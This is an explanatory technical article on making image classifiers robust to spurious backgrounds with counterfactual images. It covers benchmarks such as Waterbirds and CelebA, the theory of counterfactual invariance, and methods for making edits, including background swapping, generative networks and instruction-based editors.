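# Training image classifiers to ignore spurious context with counterfactual images

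## Why image classifiers rely on background, and what a counterfactual image is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species or dog breeds. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from photographs that people have labelled. Those photographs seldom show an object alone. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the example of cows, which mostly stand on grass, and camels, which mostly stand on sand. A network that can tell grass from sand will sort most pictures of the two animals correctly even if it has learned little about the animals themselves, and it may well classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

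The grass here is spurious context, meaning a part of an image, usually the background, that tends to appear with the label in the training data but does not make the label true. Some remedies train the classifier on edited copies of its images, in which a person or a program has changed only the background or only the object. These copies are called counterfactual images because they show what a photograph would have looked like if one thing in it had been different.

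### Why plain training picks up the background

The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land (bamboo or broadleaf forest) or water (ocean or lake). The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or a landbird (every other species). In the training images, about 95% of each class appears in the matching habitat, while in the test images each class is split evenly between land and water.

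In Waterbirds-100, a harder version of Waterbirds, every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) generated a version of it with the original Waterbirds code and published the image counts for both datasets in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*.

| Group | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds-100, training | Test images (either version) |
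|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 642 |

Each row is a group, which contains all images that share one label and one context. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Researchers report it alongside average accuracy because a model can misclassify nearly all waterbirds on land and still have a good average if the average gives that group little weight.

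For every image the network computes one number per class, the logit, and a higher logit means more evidence for that class. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The loss then measures how wrong the output was. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Plain training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

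minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ loss(θ; imageᵢ, labelᵢ)

The formula has no term for the reason behind a prediction, so any cue that helps predict the label lowers the average. On Waterbirds, a rule that predicts "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Backgrounds also tend to have simple features and fill most of the picture, as Roder and Schweighofer note, which makes them easier to learn than the shape of a bill.

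The 240 exceptions only partly correct this. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped plain training after a single pass through the data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. The scenery rule would score 95% and 0%, so at this stage the network behaved almost as if it used only the scenery. The shortage of waterbirds, which made up fewer than a quarter of the images, probably contributed. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Yet on new images its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, against an average of 97.3%, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule from them that carried over to other birds.

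Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, trace the problem to the arithmetic of the network. They consider convolutional networks, whose last stage divides the image into a coarse grid of patches (7 by 7 in their main experiments). In the networks they analyse, each logit is exactly the sum of contributions from the patches, so one can split it in two:

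logit for a class = contributions from object patches + contributions from context patches

Cross-entropy depends only on the logits, and so only on this total. A given amount of evidence lowers the loss equally whether it comes from the bird or the forest behind it. Setpal and Liu conclude that neither the network nor its training objective has a built-in way to tell object from context.

### How large the failure is

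Setpal and Liu took a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on Waterbirds-100. It correctly classified 98% of birds in their usual habitat but only 41% of birds in the other habitat. Guessing between the two classes would give about 50%, so the background was biasing predictions towards the wrong class, not just making the birds harder to classify.

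They also measured the share of the prediction that came from context, by dividing the sum of the absolute contributions of the context patches by the sum for all patches. The share was 46%, but this is a rough estimate, since a version of the network with a finer 14 by 14 grid gave 59% on the same data.

Waterbirds-100 is an extreme case by design. On ImageNet-BG, a test set of ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with standard training fell from 82.9% to 74.8%. That loss of about 8 points is real, but much smaller than the 57-point loss on Waterbirds-100. Natural photographs of one class have many different backgrounds, which presumably makes any single background a less reliable cue.

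Even a few exceptions matter a great deal. Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 plainly on the standard Waterbirds images and got a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. When they removed the 240 exceptions, which made up 5% of the training set, and trained again, the figure fell to 33.4%. Their 74.9% is well above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 for the same kind of network. Only Roder and Schweighofer randomly cropped and flipped their training images, which may explain part of the gap. Because the results of plain training vary between studies, a new method should be compared with a plain baseline from the same study.

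It would be convenient if large pretrained models had made the problem go away. Roder and Schweighofer tested three of them on Waterbirds without any further training:

| Model, used as it comes | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6% | 86.5% |

CLIP matches images with text, and here its answer was the class name closest to the image. SAM 3 outlines whatever object is named in a prompt, and its answer was the class with the largest outlined area, a rather indirect way to use a segmentation model. Qwen3-VL answers questions about images, and its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background. Its accuracy dropped significantly without that instruction.

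I would not read the CLIP figure purely as reliance on background.

Petryk and colleagues point out that CLIP may have been trained on too few pictures labelled "landbird" or "waterbird" to learn those terms well. On Spawrious, a dataset of dogs against varied backgrounds, the same CLIP model reached worst-group accuracies between 79.6% and 92.4%. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to CLIP's training data having many dog pictures and no strong link between breed and background. A pretrained model can therefore be robust on one task and poor on another, so its robustness has to be tested on each task.

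### Two kinds of edit

A counterfactual image is a version of an image with one thing changed and the rest kept the same. The original and one edited version form a counterfactual pair. For example, the original might be a photograph of a gull on a lake, labeled "waterbird".

Suppose an editor replaces the lake with a bamboo forest but leaves the gull unchanged. The picture still shows a waterbird, so the edit is label-preserving. Training on both images encourages the classifier to ignore the background, because the correct label is the same for both.

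Now suppose the editor keeps the lake and replaces the gull with a sparrow. This is a label-changing edit, because the correct label becomes "landbird". Removing the gull and filling the gap with water is also a label-changing edit, because the picture no longer shows a waterbird. The scenery is identical in both images of the pair, so the classifier has to use what changed to label them both correctly.

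Neither kind of pair is enough alone. A classifier that labeled every picture "landbird" would give the same label to both images in every label-preserving pair, so training still needs the ordinary classification loss. A label-changing pair shows that the bird matters, but a classifier could get both images right and still give some weight to the lake.

The two kinds of pair are also used differently in training. With label-preserving pairs, one can add a penalty for outputs that differ between the two images. With label-changing pairs, one can add a loss term that encourages the input gradient to align with the difference between the two images. The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel, so it shows how much, and in which direction, the output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

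Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used Waterbirds-100 to train some classifiers to identify the bird and others to identify the background. The training images fit both tasks equally well because landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water. Swapping a lake for a forest preserves the bird label but changes the background label. The images alone don't show which task is intended, so whoever makes the edits has to supply that information.

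Here, "counterfactual" covers both images with the object removed and images with a new background. According to Roder and Schweighofer, Chang and colleagues use the word in their 2021 method only for images with the object removed, and call images with a new background "factual".

### The datasets

Waterbirds is still commonly used, though it has flaws. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a "Corrected Waterbirds" with repaired labels, so some errors on the original version come from wrong labels. The same paper reports that most of the compared methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the minority group changed.

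ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with their labels during training. It takes little compute and is easy to control, but in *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call it over-simplistic, since a flat colour doesn't resemble a real background.

**CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious cue is gender, which is much harder to cut out and replace than a background. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In the 2019 study, plain training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

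**COCO** is a collection of everyday photographs with object outlines and several written captions per image. The captions make it convenient for label-changing edits. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) describes an automatic method that changes a caption's wording and creates a pair of images that differ only in what the new wording requires, so the spurious features stay the same.

**Spawrious** has 152,064 computer-generated images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In its one-to-one setting, each breed has its own background in 97% of the images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining training images all share one background, whatever the breed. In the test images, each breed appears against a background new to that breed. In the many-to-many setting, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share two others, and the test swaps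 the two pairs of backgrounds. Both settings have easy, medium and hard versions. Roder and Schweighofer found that the difficulty labels for the many-to-many setting differ between the paper and its published code, so "hard" results from different studies may not be comparable.

### The order of the work

1. Decide what the classifier should ignore.
2. Make the edited images and check them.
3. Choose a loss and tune how much it counts.
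4. Test whether predictions still change with the context.
5. Weigh the invariance gained against accuracy on natural images.

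## Deciding what the classifier should ignore

Before anyone can edit the spurious context, someone has to decide what it is. The training data cannot make that decision for them.

### Why the training data cannot settle the question

Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, illustrate the problem with a chain of three variables:

z₁ → y → z₂

In the diagram z₁ → y → z₂, each arrow means that the variable on its left helps cause the variable on its right. The label is y, and z₁ and z₂ are features. The link between z₁ and y is the same in every setting, but the link between y and z₂ can change. Both features predict the label in the training data.

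Suppose z₁ matches the label in 75% of the training images and z₂ matches it in 90%. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will rely mostly on z₂. If the link between y and z₂ later reverses, a rule based on z₂ will be right only 10% of the time, while one based on z₁ will still be right 75% of the time. But if the link between y and z₁ changes instead, z₂ is the better choice. The training images are the same in both cases. We can't infer the direction of the arrows from them either, because the reversed chain z₂ → y → z₁ can produce every combination of the three variables as often as the original chain does. With more images of the same kind, we could estimate the 75% and the 90% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which of them will last.

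ColoredMNIST is a dataset of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed in the test images. Bai and colleagues trained a classifier in the standard way on image features from CLIP, and it learned to use colour. It scored 85.2% on images like the training ones and 9.3% on the test images, where random guessing would score 50%.

A feature is suspect if its link with the label varies between settings, so it helps to know which setting each image came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that without knowing this, learning the invariant features is impossible unless one adds assumptions or other information. Label-preserving edits are one way to add such information.

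### What invariance means

Let X be the image and Z the thing that should not affect the prediction, such as the habitat. X(z) is the image that would have resulted if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same, so X(lake) and X(forest) show the same gull in two places. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

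f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z,

apart from cases that have probability zero. The condition applies to each image separately and to every value of Z. A classifier that treats lakes and forests alike but reacts to snow is not invariant to habitat.

The definition takes Z as given. The analyst has to decide whether a dependence is spurious, which Veitch and colleagues call a "problem-specific judgement".

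Ordinary photographs never show the same bird in two habitats at the same moment, so nobody can check the definition on them directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that are checkable on ordinary data if each example's context is recorded. These conditions depend on whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) point out in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* that causation between a photograph and its class can run in either direction. The class causes the image when people go out to photograph particular objects, while the image causes the label when someone looks at an existing picture and labels it.

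| Causal direction | Why label and context go together | What must hold if the classifier is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes image | Common cause or selection | Among images with the same label, predictions have the same distribution in every context |
| Image causes label | Common cause | Over all images, predictions have the same distribution in every context |
| Image causes label | Selection only, and the link is purely spurious | Among images with the same label, predictions have the same distribution in every context |

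A common cause influences both the label and the context. Selection means that people created the link by how they gathered the data, for example by keeping only some combinations of label and context. The link is purely spurious if, once the context is known, the part of the image that the context does not affect contains everything useful for predicting the label.

The Waterbirds dataset shows why the causal direction matters. A bird's species exists before its picture, so the label causes the image. Waterbirds make up 85% of the training images with a water background and under 2% of those with a land background, so a perfect classifier would predict "waterbird" far more often on water. Its predictions would be independent of the background among images with the same label, because it classifies every bird correctly, but not across all images together. A loss term that enforced independence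 across all images would therefore push the classifier away from correct answers.

Veitch and colleagues saw a similar failure in experiments on text. They trained a language model to tell from Amazon reviews whether a product was in the clothing category, a case where the label causes the text. Penalising differences over all reviews together made the predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, while penalising differences among reviews with the same label made them less sensitive.

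Even the right condition is weaker than invariance, because it constrains only the overall distribution of scores. A change of background could make two gulls swap scores without changing that distribution. Edited pairs avoid this problem because they let us compare f(X(z)) with f(X(z′)) directly, as long as the edit changes only Z. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) extends the conditions to general causal graphs and to contexts that vary continuously.

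### When both images of a pair should get the same prediction

Bai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the most robust classifier gives equal predictions to both images of a counterfactual pair. They consider a set of environments, meaning settings in which images arise, such as different hospitals or regions. The optimally robust classifier h* is the one with the lowest average loss in its worst environment:

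h* = the h that minimises the maximum, over environments e, of the average loss of h in e

Judging a classifier by its worst environment is itself a choice, and it can cost accuracy on ordinary images.

Now take two images that arise from the same random circumstances in two environments. If the environments differ only in variables that are not causes of the label, direct or indirect, then h* gives both images the same prediction, again apart from cases with probability zero. The proof relies on these assumptions:

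- The causes of the label work the same way in every environment, and so do the processes that produce the label and the image from the underlying variables.
- The loss is strictly convex, so that for each set of stable features one prediction is better than all others.
- For any value of the changeable variables, some environment can make that value (almost) certain.

The argument also depends on the image showing the stable features, since the image is the classifier's only input. If an edit hid the bird behind reeds, the argument would fail.

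A small example shows why the result holds. Suppose that among images with certain stable features, 75% have label 1 and the rest have label 0. If the classifier outputs the same number a for all of them and the loss is the squared error, its average loss is (a − 0.75)² + 0.1875. This is lowest when a = 0.75, where the loss is 0.1875.

Suppose instead that the classifier outputs 0.9 when the background is water and 0.6 when it is land. In an environment where every background is water, or one where every background is land, the background carries no information and the loss is 0.21. The classifier may do better where the background tracks the label, but h* has to do well in the worst case, and an output of 0.75 on both backgrounds gives a loss of 0.1875 in every environment. The same reasoning rules out any other dependence on the background, so h* gives both images of the pair the same output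 because they have the same stable features.

This argument depends heavily on which environments are assumed to be possible. If a water background made a waterbird at least somewhat more likely in every environment, modest use of the background would not hurt performance in any of them, and the classifier with the best worst-case performance might still use it.

The criterion "not a cause of the label" also needs care with photographs. If the species causes the shape of the bill, then the bill is not a cause of the label either, but a bird classifier should still use it. The causal chain of Bai and colleagues fits best when an annotator looks at the bill and then assigns the label. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen instead draw the arrows from the class to the image. They separate "core" features, whose distribution within a class stays the same, from "style" features, which outside influences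 can change. This distinction gives a more practical test for an edit, because one can ask whether the habitat could change while the bird remained a waterbird.

### How much one has to know

Bai and colleagues distinguish four levels of knowledge about spurious features.

| Level | What people know | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | An exact rule for what is irrelevant | Build the rule into the model | SchNet, a network for molecules with their symmetries built in |
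| 2 | Which features are irrelevant, but no exact rule | Edit examples or collect pairs | A cow whose background an editor has replaced |
| 1 | That two sources differ only in irrelevant ways | Record the same object with both | One sample under two similar microscopes |
| 0 | Nothing | Probably nothing | The chain z₁ → y → z₂ with no further information |

Most work with counterfactual images belongs to level 2. Someone can say that the background is irrelevant to "cow" without being able to write a formula for "background", and an image with the background edited is enough to show what they mean. X-rays with and without visible fluid lines also belong to level 2 if an expert says that the lines should not affect the diagnosis.

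At level 1, nobody has to name the spurious feature. Bai and colleagues suggest imaging the same patient on two X-ray machines. Any difference between the images then counts as irrelevant, even one that nobody has noticed. This relies on the strong assumption that none of the differences matter for the diagnosis. If a small lesion is visible only in the image from the machine with finer resolution, the classifier would learn from the pair to ignore the lesion. Pairing images of different patients from the two machines would be worse, because the patients themselves differ.

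### Three doubtful cases

In a footnote, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of "elephant" or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. They also trained a small network to tell elephants from horses on 1,850 images, including greyscale copies of 250 elephant pictures. Trained without a penalty, the network misclassified 24% of ordinary test images and just over half of test images in which the horses had been made grey and the elephants reddish brown. When they added a penalty for predictions that varied between versions of the same elephant, the error was about 30% on both test sets.

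Treating colour as irrelevant added about 6 points of error on ordinary photographs and removed more than 20 on the recoloured ones. The plain network would be better for sorting photographs from a nature reserve, but a classifier for recognising elephants in picture books should ignore colour. An outline of the animal would not be enough to decide whether colour is relevant, because the grey is on the elephant itself.

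**Habitat and species.** Gulls do spend much of their time near water. Lynch and colleagues note that spurious features are not always harmful and that people use context too. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so statisticians would call their correlation spurious, but it is stable and useful for prediction.

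In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of all images show waterbirds, but 85% of images with a water background do. If the same frequencies hold where people use the classifier, the background is strong evidence for identifying a distant, blurred bird. In the test set, waterbirds make up 22% of the images on either background, so the background doesn't help identify them. Photographs from a survey of one stretch of coast may resemble the training set, but developers of a classifier for photographs from anywhere should not assume that theirs will. The survey team could also train the classifier to ignore the background, then combine its output with the known local frequencies of waterbirds in each habitat, which they can update without retraining.

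**Hair and gender in portraits.** The same attribute can be the label in one task and something to ignore in another. In the usual CelebA task, hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious cue. In one experiment by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, gender was the label and glasses were the spurious cue. Most men in the training data wore glasses and most women did not. Plain training gave an error of 2% on similar images and 39% when the pattern was reversed. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also list hair colour among the style features of images of people.

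An editor who turns a portrait of a woman into one of a man may also shorten the hair. The editor has to decide whether length is part of the hair or part of the gender cue, because otherwise the pair has no clear meaning. Veitch and colleagues note that when Z, the attribute to be ignored, is a protected one such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which some people may want even if using the cue would improve accuracy.

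### Questions to ask before calling a context spurious

Bell and Wang reviewed how machine-learning papers justify calling a correlation spurious, and found that very few used a causal definition. Most papers appealed to relevance to the task, generalisation to new data, similarity to how people judge, or the avoidance of harm. One of their examples is a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays from three hospitals. It had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, because the position of the token differed between hospitals and so did the frequency of the disease. The token fails on all four grounds, which makes it an easy case. Habitat and elephant grey do not, and for contexts like these more specific questions help:

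1. What would make the label wrong? "Contains a gull" and "shows a place where gulls nest" call for different edits of the same photograph.
2. Could the context change while the label stayed correct? If not, the edit is label-changing, and a penalty for different predictions would teach the classifier a mistake.
3. Does the edit change anything else that bears on the label, such as the length of the hair or the visibility of the bill?
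4. Will the link between context and label hold wherever people use the classifier? If it will, ignoring the context may only lose accuracy.
5. What should the classifier do when the object is missing? Lynch and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger a class by itself, as when an empty lake comes out as "waterbird".
6. Would a careful person use this cue, and would the people whom the decision affects accept it? A doctor would not diagnose pneumonia from a metal token, even in a hospital where the token happened to predict it.

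## Making the edited images

After deciding that habitat is irrelevant to a bird's class, researchers need pairs of images that differ only in habitat. No method produces these exactly, and training penalizes the classifier for differing predictions on a pair, whatever causes the difference. If editing the background also blurs the bill, the classifier will learn to ignore the bill.

### Photographing the same object twice

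The most faithful pair is two real photographs of one object, such as a mug on a desk and then on a lawn, or the same patient on two X-ray machines, as Bai and colleagues suggest. Such pairs have no pasted edges or invented pixels. But someone has to take the second photograph, which is rarely possible for an existing dataset, and some scenes, such as a wild gull in a bamboo forest, can't be staged. The light, camera angle and pose also tend to change between the two shots, so the classifier learns to ignore these as well, which is probably useful for a bird classifier.

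An easier substitute is to pair images of two different objects of the same class. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, measured how much worse this works on ColoredMNIST, where digit colours mislead the classifier.

| How they made the pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One image of a digit, recoloured | 72.8% |
| Two similar images of the same digit | 67.2% |
| Two random images of the same digit | 62.6% |

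Plain training scored 16.1%, and wrong labels in the data cap accuracy at 75%, so even random pairs removed much of the reliance on colour. Surner and colleagues strengthened the correction for the two imperfect kinds of pair, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. To find similar images, they also used a second network trained on greyscale copies, which could not use colour, but no such simple filter exists for habitat.

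### Cutting, pasting and filling

Most background edits are composites. A person or a segmentation network outlines the object in a mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. A program then computes each pixel of the new image as

new image = m × object image + (1 − m) × new background

Mask values between 0 and 1 along the outline blend the two images and soften the edge. Swapping backgrounds this way requires a mask for every object and a stock of backgrounds, but almost no computing. Surner and colleagues made their Waterbirds-100 pairs with such swaps, and their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.9% with only 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208.

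The formula ignores light, scale and perspective, so a gull from a bright lake may appear in a dim forest, hovering and far too large. Another training photograph can supply the new background, but only after an infilling network has replaced the bird already in it. The network takes an image with a hole in it and fills the hole with something plausible, based on the surroundings.

Infilling can also remove the bird, which changes the image's label. But if the mask misses a wing tip, the network may draw another bird to match it.

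### AutoBackSwap step by step

Roder and Schweighofer designed AutoBackSwap for datasets without object outlines. It starts with a small amount of manual labelling. One annotator went through 287 Waterbirds images, about 6% of the training set, and marked which patches in a 16 by 16 grid contained part of the bird. This took a little over four hours, or just under a minute per image.

A small network, the detector, then learned from these labels to estimate how likely each patch of a new image is to show the bird. One appendix gives its architecture as EfficientNet-B0 and another as ResNet-50, so anyone reproducing the work should check the published code. The detector processed the whole training set, and applying two thresholds to its estimates produced two masks for each image.

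The mask for cutting out the bird keeps only patches that very probably show the bird, because any strip of lake left around a gull preserves the link between gulls and water. The mask for removing the bird from its background takes out every patch that might contain some of it, so a doubtful patch at the edge of a wing ends up in neither image. Roder and Schweighofer set both thresholds by looking at random examples. The classifier did virtually as well when they instead chose the thresholds automatically, from the detector's error rates on labelled images they had held back.

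AOT-GAN, an existing infilling network, then fills the hole in each background. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in dozens of steps, often give slightly better-looking results but need much more computation.

In the last step, the program randomly resizes, rotates and shifts each cut-out bird and pastes it onto a random background. AutoBackSwap picks a class at random and takes the background from an image of that class. Choosing land or water with equal probability would be better, but that requires habitat labels. In Waterbirds, almost every bird appears in its usual habitat, so the two methods give nearly the same result, with water in about half the backgrounds.

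Drawing from all backgrounds without balancing would give water only 26% of the time, but the exact mix seems to matter little. On a training set with no exceptions to the link between label and habitat, the three ways of drawing backgrounds led to worst-group accuracies between 91.7% and 92.2%, against 33.4% for plain training. All three break that link by picking the background without regard to the bird.

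AutoBackSwap trains the classifier on the composites with the ordinary classification loss, without comparing them in pairs. Pasting one cut-out onto two backgrounds gives a pair of images with the same label, so the same pipeline could also supply images for a consistency penalty.

### Which parts of the pipeline need care

Roder and Schweighofer varied the grid size and the number of labelled images, again on Waterbirds without exceptions. Grids of 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 patches lowered worst-group accuracy substantially, regardless of how many images had labels. Grids finer than 16 by 16 helped a little, but only with enough labelled images, because fine masks are harder to predict. Overall accuracy stayed largely stable except with very coarse grids and few labels, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy could miss the drop in worst-group accuracy.

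They also simulated annotators with different habits, using the exact bird outlines that come with Waterbirds. In the reference case, the annotator marked a patch as bird if the bird covered at least a quarter of it. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the annotator marked every patch with even a single pixel of bird, but it fell sharply when the annotator marked only patches that the bird filled completely.

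Masks that are too small probably do harm in two ways. The cut-out bird loses thin parts such as the bill and legs, and those parts stay in the background, where they later appear beside a bird of another class. Masks that are too large leave a rim of the old habitat around each bird. This rim still predicts the label, but here it did less harm than damaging the bird. Annotators should therefore include a patch in the mask when in doubt.

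Better masks might still help. On Spurious Vehicles, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of four vehicle types, replacing the learned detector with full segmentations raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were only three runs, with a spread of about 2 points.

Infilling quality mattered less than one might expect. Roder and Schweighofer replaced AOT-GAN with five crude fillings: shuffled patches from the rest of the background, shuffled pixels, the image's average colour, a constant grey, and random noise. AOT-GAN did best, but only by about 2 points of worst-group accuracy and 1 point of overall accuracy. Shuffled patches, shuffled pixels and the average colour came close behind, while grey and noise did worst.

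A likely reason is that the flaw carries no information about the label. The bird-shaped smudge is part of the background, which the program chooses independently of the bird it pastes there. Crude infilling would be much riskier in a label-changing edit, where the smudge appears only in images without a bird.

Waterbirds is also an easy test for composites, because its original images are already cut-outs pasted onto backgrounds, so both the training and test images have seams. AutoBackSwap also beat plain training in nearly all tests on Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles, which contain no pasted objects, so seams are less likely to be a serious problem. But a text-to-image model generated both of those datasets, so none of the three shows how well the composites work for ordinary photographs.

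A large segmentation model can sometimes replace the detector. SAM 3 failed to find the dog in fewer than 0.1% of Spawrious images, but it is about 30 times larger than the detector and may do poorly on industrial or scientific images that differ from its training data. Roder and Schweighofer point out that if it works on the whole training set, there is no reason to train a detector.

### Translating and generating images

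Some contexts, such as the look of a particular scanner or the light at dusk, have no outline, so they can't be cut out of an image. A CycleGAN, a design from 2017, can learn to translate whole images between two contexts without matched pairs. One network makes images from the first context look like those from the second, and another does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish translated images from real ones, which pushes the first two to produce realistic results. An extra loss penalizes differences between an original image and the same image after it has been translated to the other context and back.

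The method needs a context label for every image and plenty of images of the same class in both contexts, and Waterbirds has too few waterbirds on land. Training on both classes together does not solve the problem, because water scenes mostly show waterbirds and land scenes almost never do. When a network learns to make land scenes look like water scenes, training also pushes it to turn a sparrow into a gull. The loss that compares the original image with the one converted back may not prevent this, because the second network can turn the gull back into a sparrow.

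In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) generate the parts of an image separately instead of using translation. One network produces the object's shape as a mask, a second produces its texture, and a third produces the background. The compositing formula above, which has no learned parameters, then combines the three.

All three networks start from BigGAN, an existing generator that makes a picture from a class name and some random numbers. During training, a separate generator without the three-part structure makes a complete picture, and the three networks, given the same class and random numbers, have to reproduce it together. That requirement alone would let one network draw everything, so each network also has its own loss:

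- For shape, an existing network called U2-Net marks the most conspicuous object. Further terms push each mask value towards 0 or 1 and prevent the mask from covering everything or nothing.
- For texture, the program crops patches from where the mask is strongest and tiles them into a grid. The texture network has to produce something similar, so it fills the frame with feathers or fur and no outline.
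- For the background, U2-Net looks for a conspicuous object again, and the loss rewards pictures in which it finds none. The object shrinks during training and finally disappears, and scenery takes its place.

After training, each network can receive a different class. One of Sauer and Geiger's examples has the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and a diving scene as its background. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow 1,000³, or a billion, such combinations. A label-preserving pair for a shape classifier would have the same shape and texture but different backgrounds.

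The user needs to supply only class labels, and one graphics processor is enough for training. But the method depends on ready-made generators and object finders that suit the images, and it assumes one main object per picture. It also generates new objects instead of editing the user's photographs. U2-Net marks whatever is conspicuous, so the mask for an elephant can include parts of trees, and the "elephant" shape then carries some of that context into every new background.

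### Editing by written instruction

Newer image editors follow instructions in ordinary language, which makes them appealing for changing attributes that can't be cut out of an image. Surner and colleagues used one such editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, on CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the context to ignore is gender. They sampled 1,300 portraits from each of the four groups, including nearly all the blond men in the training set. They then generated three candidate edits of each portrait, for a total of 15,600 images.

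The instruction for a dark-haired man was to transform him into a female version while keeping his characteristics, "especially hair color, age, and position". For blond people, the instruction stated the hair colour outright, to stop it from changing along with the gender. Even so, Surner and colleagues had to discard pairs for three common reasons:

- The hair colour changed, so the label was no longer correct.
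- The gender did not change, so the pair taught nothing about it.
- Something else changed markedly, such as accessories, skin tone or the position of the head.

The remaining pairs were flawed too, because their images differed in more than gender. Gender and hairstyle are correlated in the photographs used to train such editors, and changing one often requires changing the other to keep the portrait realistic. One image in each pair is also a photograph, while the other is generated. Training on these pairs still improved accuracy on the worst-performing group, but Surner and colleagues say the quality of the pairs limited the improvement.

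Diffusion editors that take attributes instead of written instructions have the same trouble. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, trained one on small celebrity portraits, with separate controls for smiling, an open mouth and glasses. In early experiments, changing the smile sometimes removed hair or glasses as well. They attributed this to spurious correlations, so the editor had the same kind of fault that its images might help correct in a classifier. To prevent this, they gave the editor four more attributes (male, lipstick, baldness and hats) and held these fixed during every edit.

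Increasing the strength of an edit does not solve the problem. When Rasal and colleagues added or removed glasses, they checked the result with a separate classifier and measured how different the edited face looked from an unedited reconstruction. Their simpler editor encodes only the spatial structure of the original image, while the other also encodes a summary of the image's content and keeps that summary fixed during the edit.

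| Editor and strength | Glasses as requested (F1 score, higher is better) | Visible difference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only, no extra strength | 94.1 | 0.119 |
| Structure only, high strength | 99.3 | 0.197 |
| Structure and summary, high strength | 97.7 | 0.107 |

Some difference is unavoidable, since glasses change a face. But the simpler editor gained 5 points of reliability while greatly increasing other changes, whereas using the summary kept the face much closer to the original and was only slightly less reliable. For pairs that go into a consistency penalty, the method in the third row looks like the better choice, because one can discard a pair in which the glasses did not change, but small changes throughout the face are hard to spot.

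More recent work tries to separate the attributes before editing. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe the common failure in which an edit of hair colour changes gender too. Their method, DiDAE, first passes the image through a large pretrained network, which turns it into a vector z. A dictionary lists directions in the space of such vectors, ideally one for each attribute. An edit moves z a distance δ along a single direction v,

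z′ = z + δv

and a diffusion model then draws the image that belongs to z′. The distance stays within the range found in real data.

Each edit takes one addition and then one image generation, whereas many earlier methods repeatedly adjust the image by computing gradients through the whole diffusion process. Bender and colleagues claim a speed-up of up to 2,000 times over the state of the art. If some attributes are labelled, they can fit directions that match those attributes and are at right angles to one another. They can also find directions automatically without labels, but someone then has to work out what each one means.

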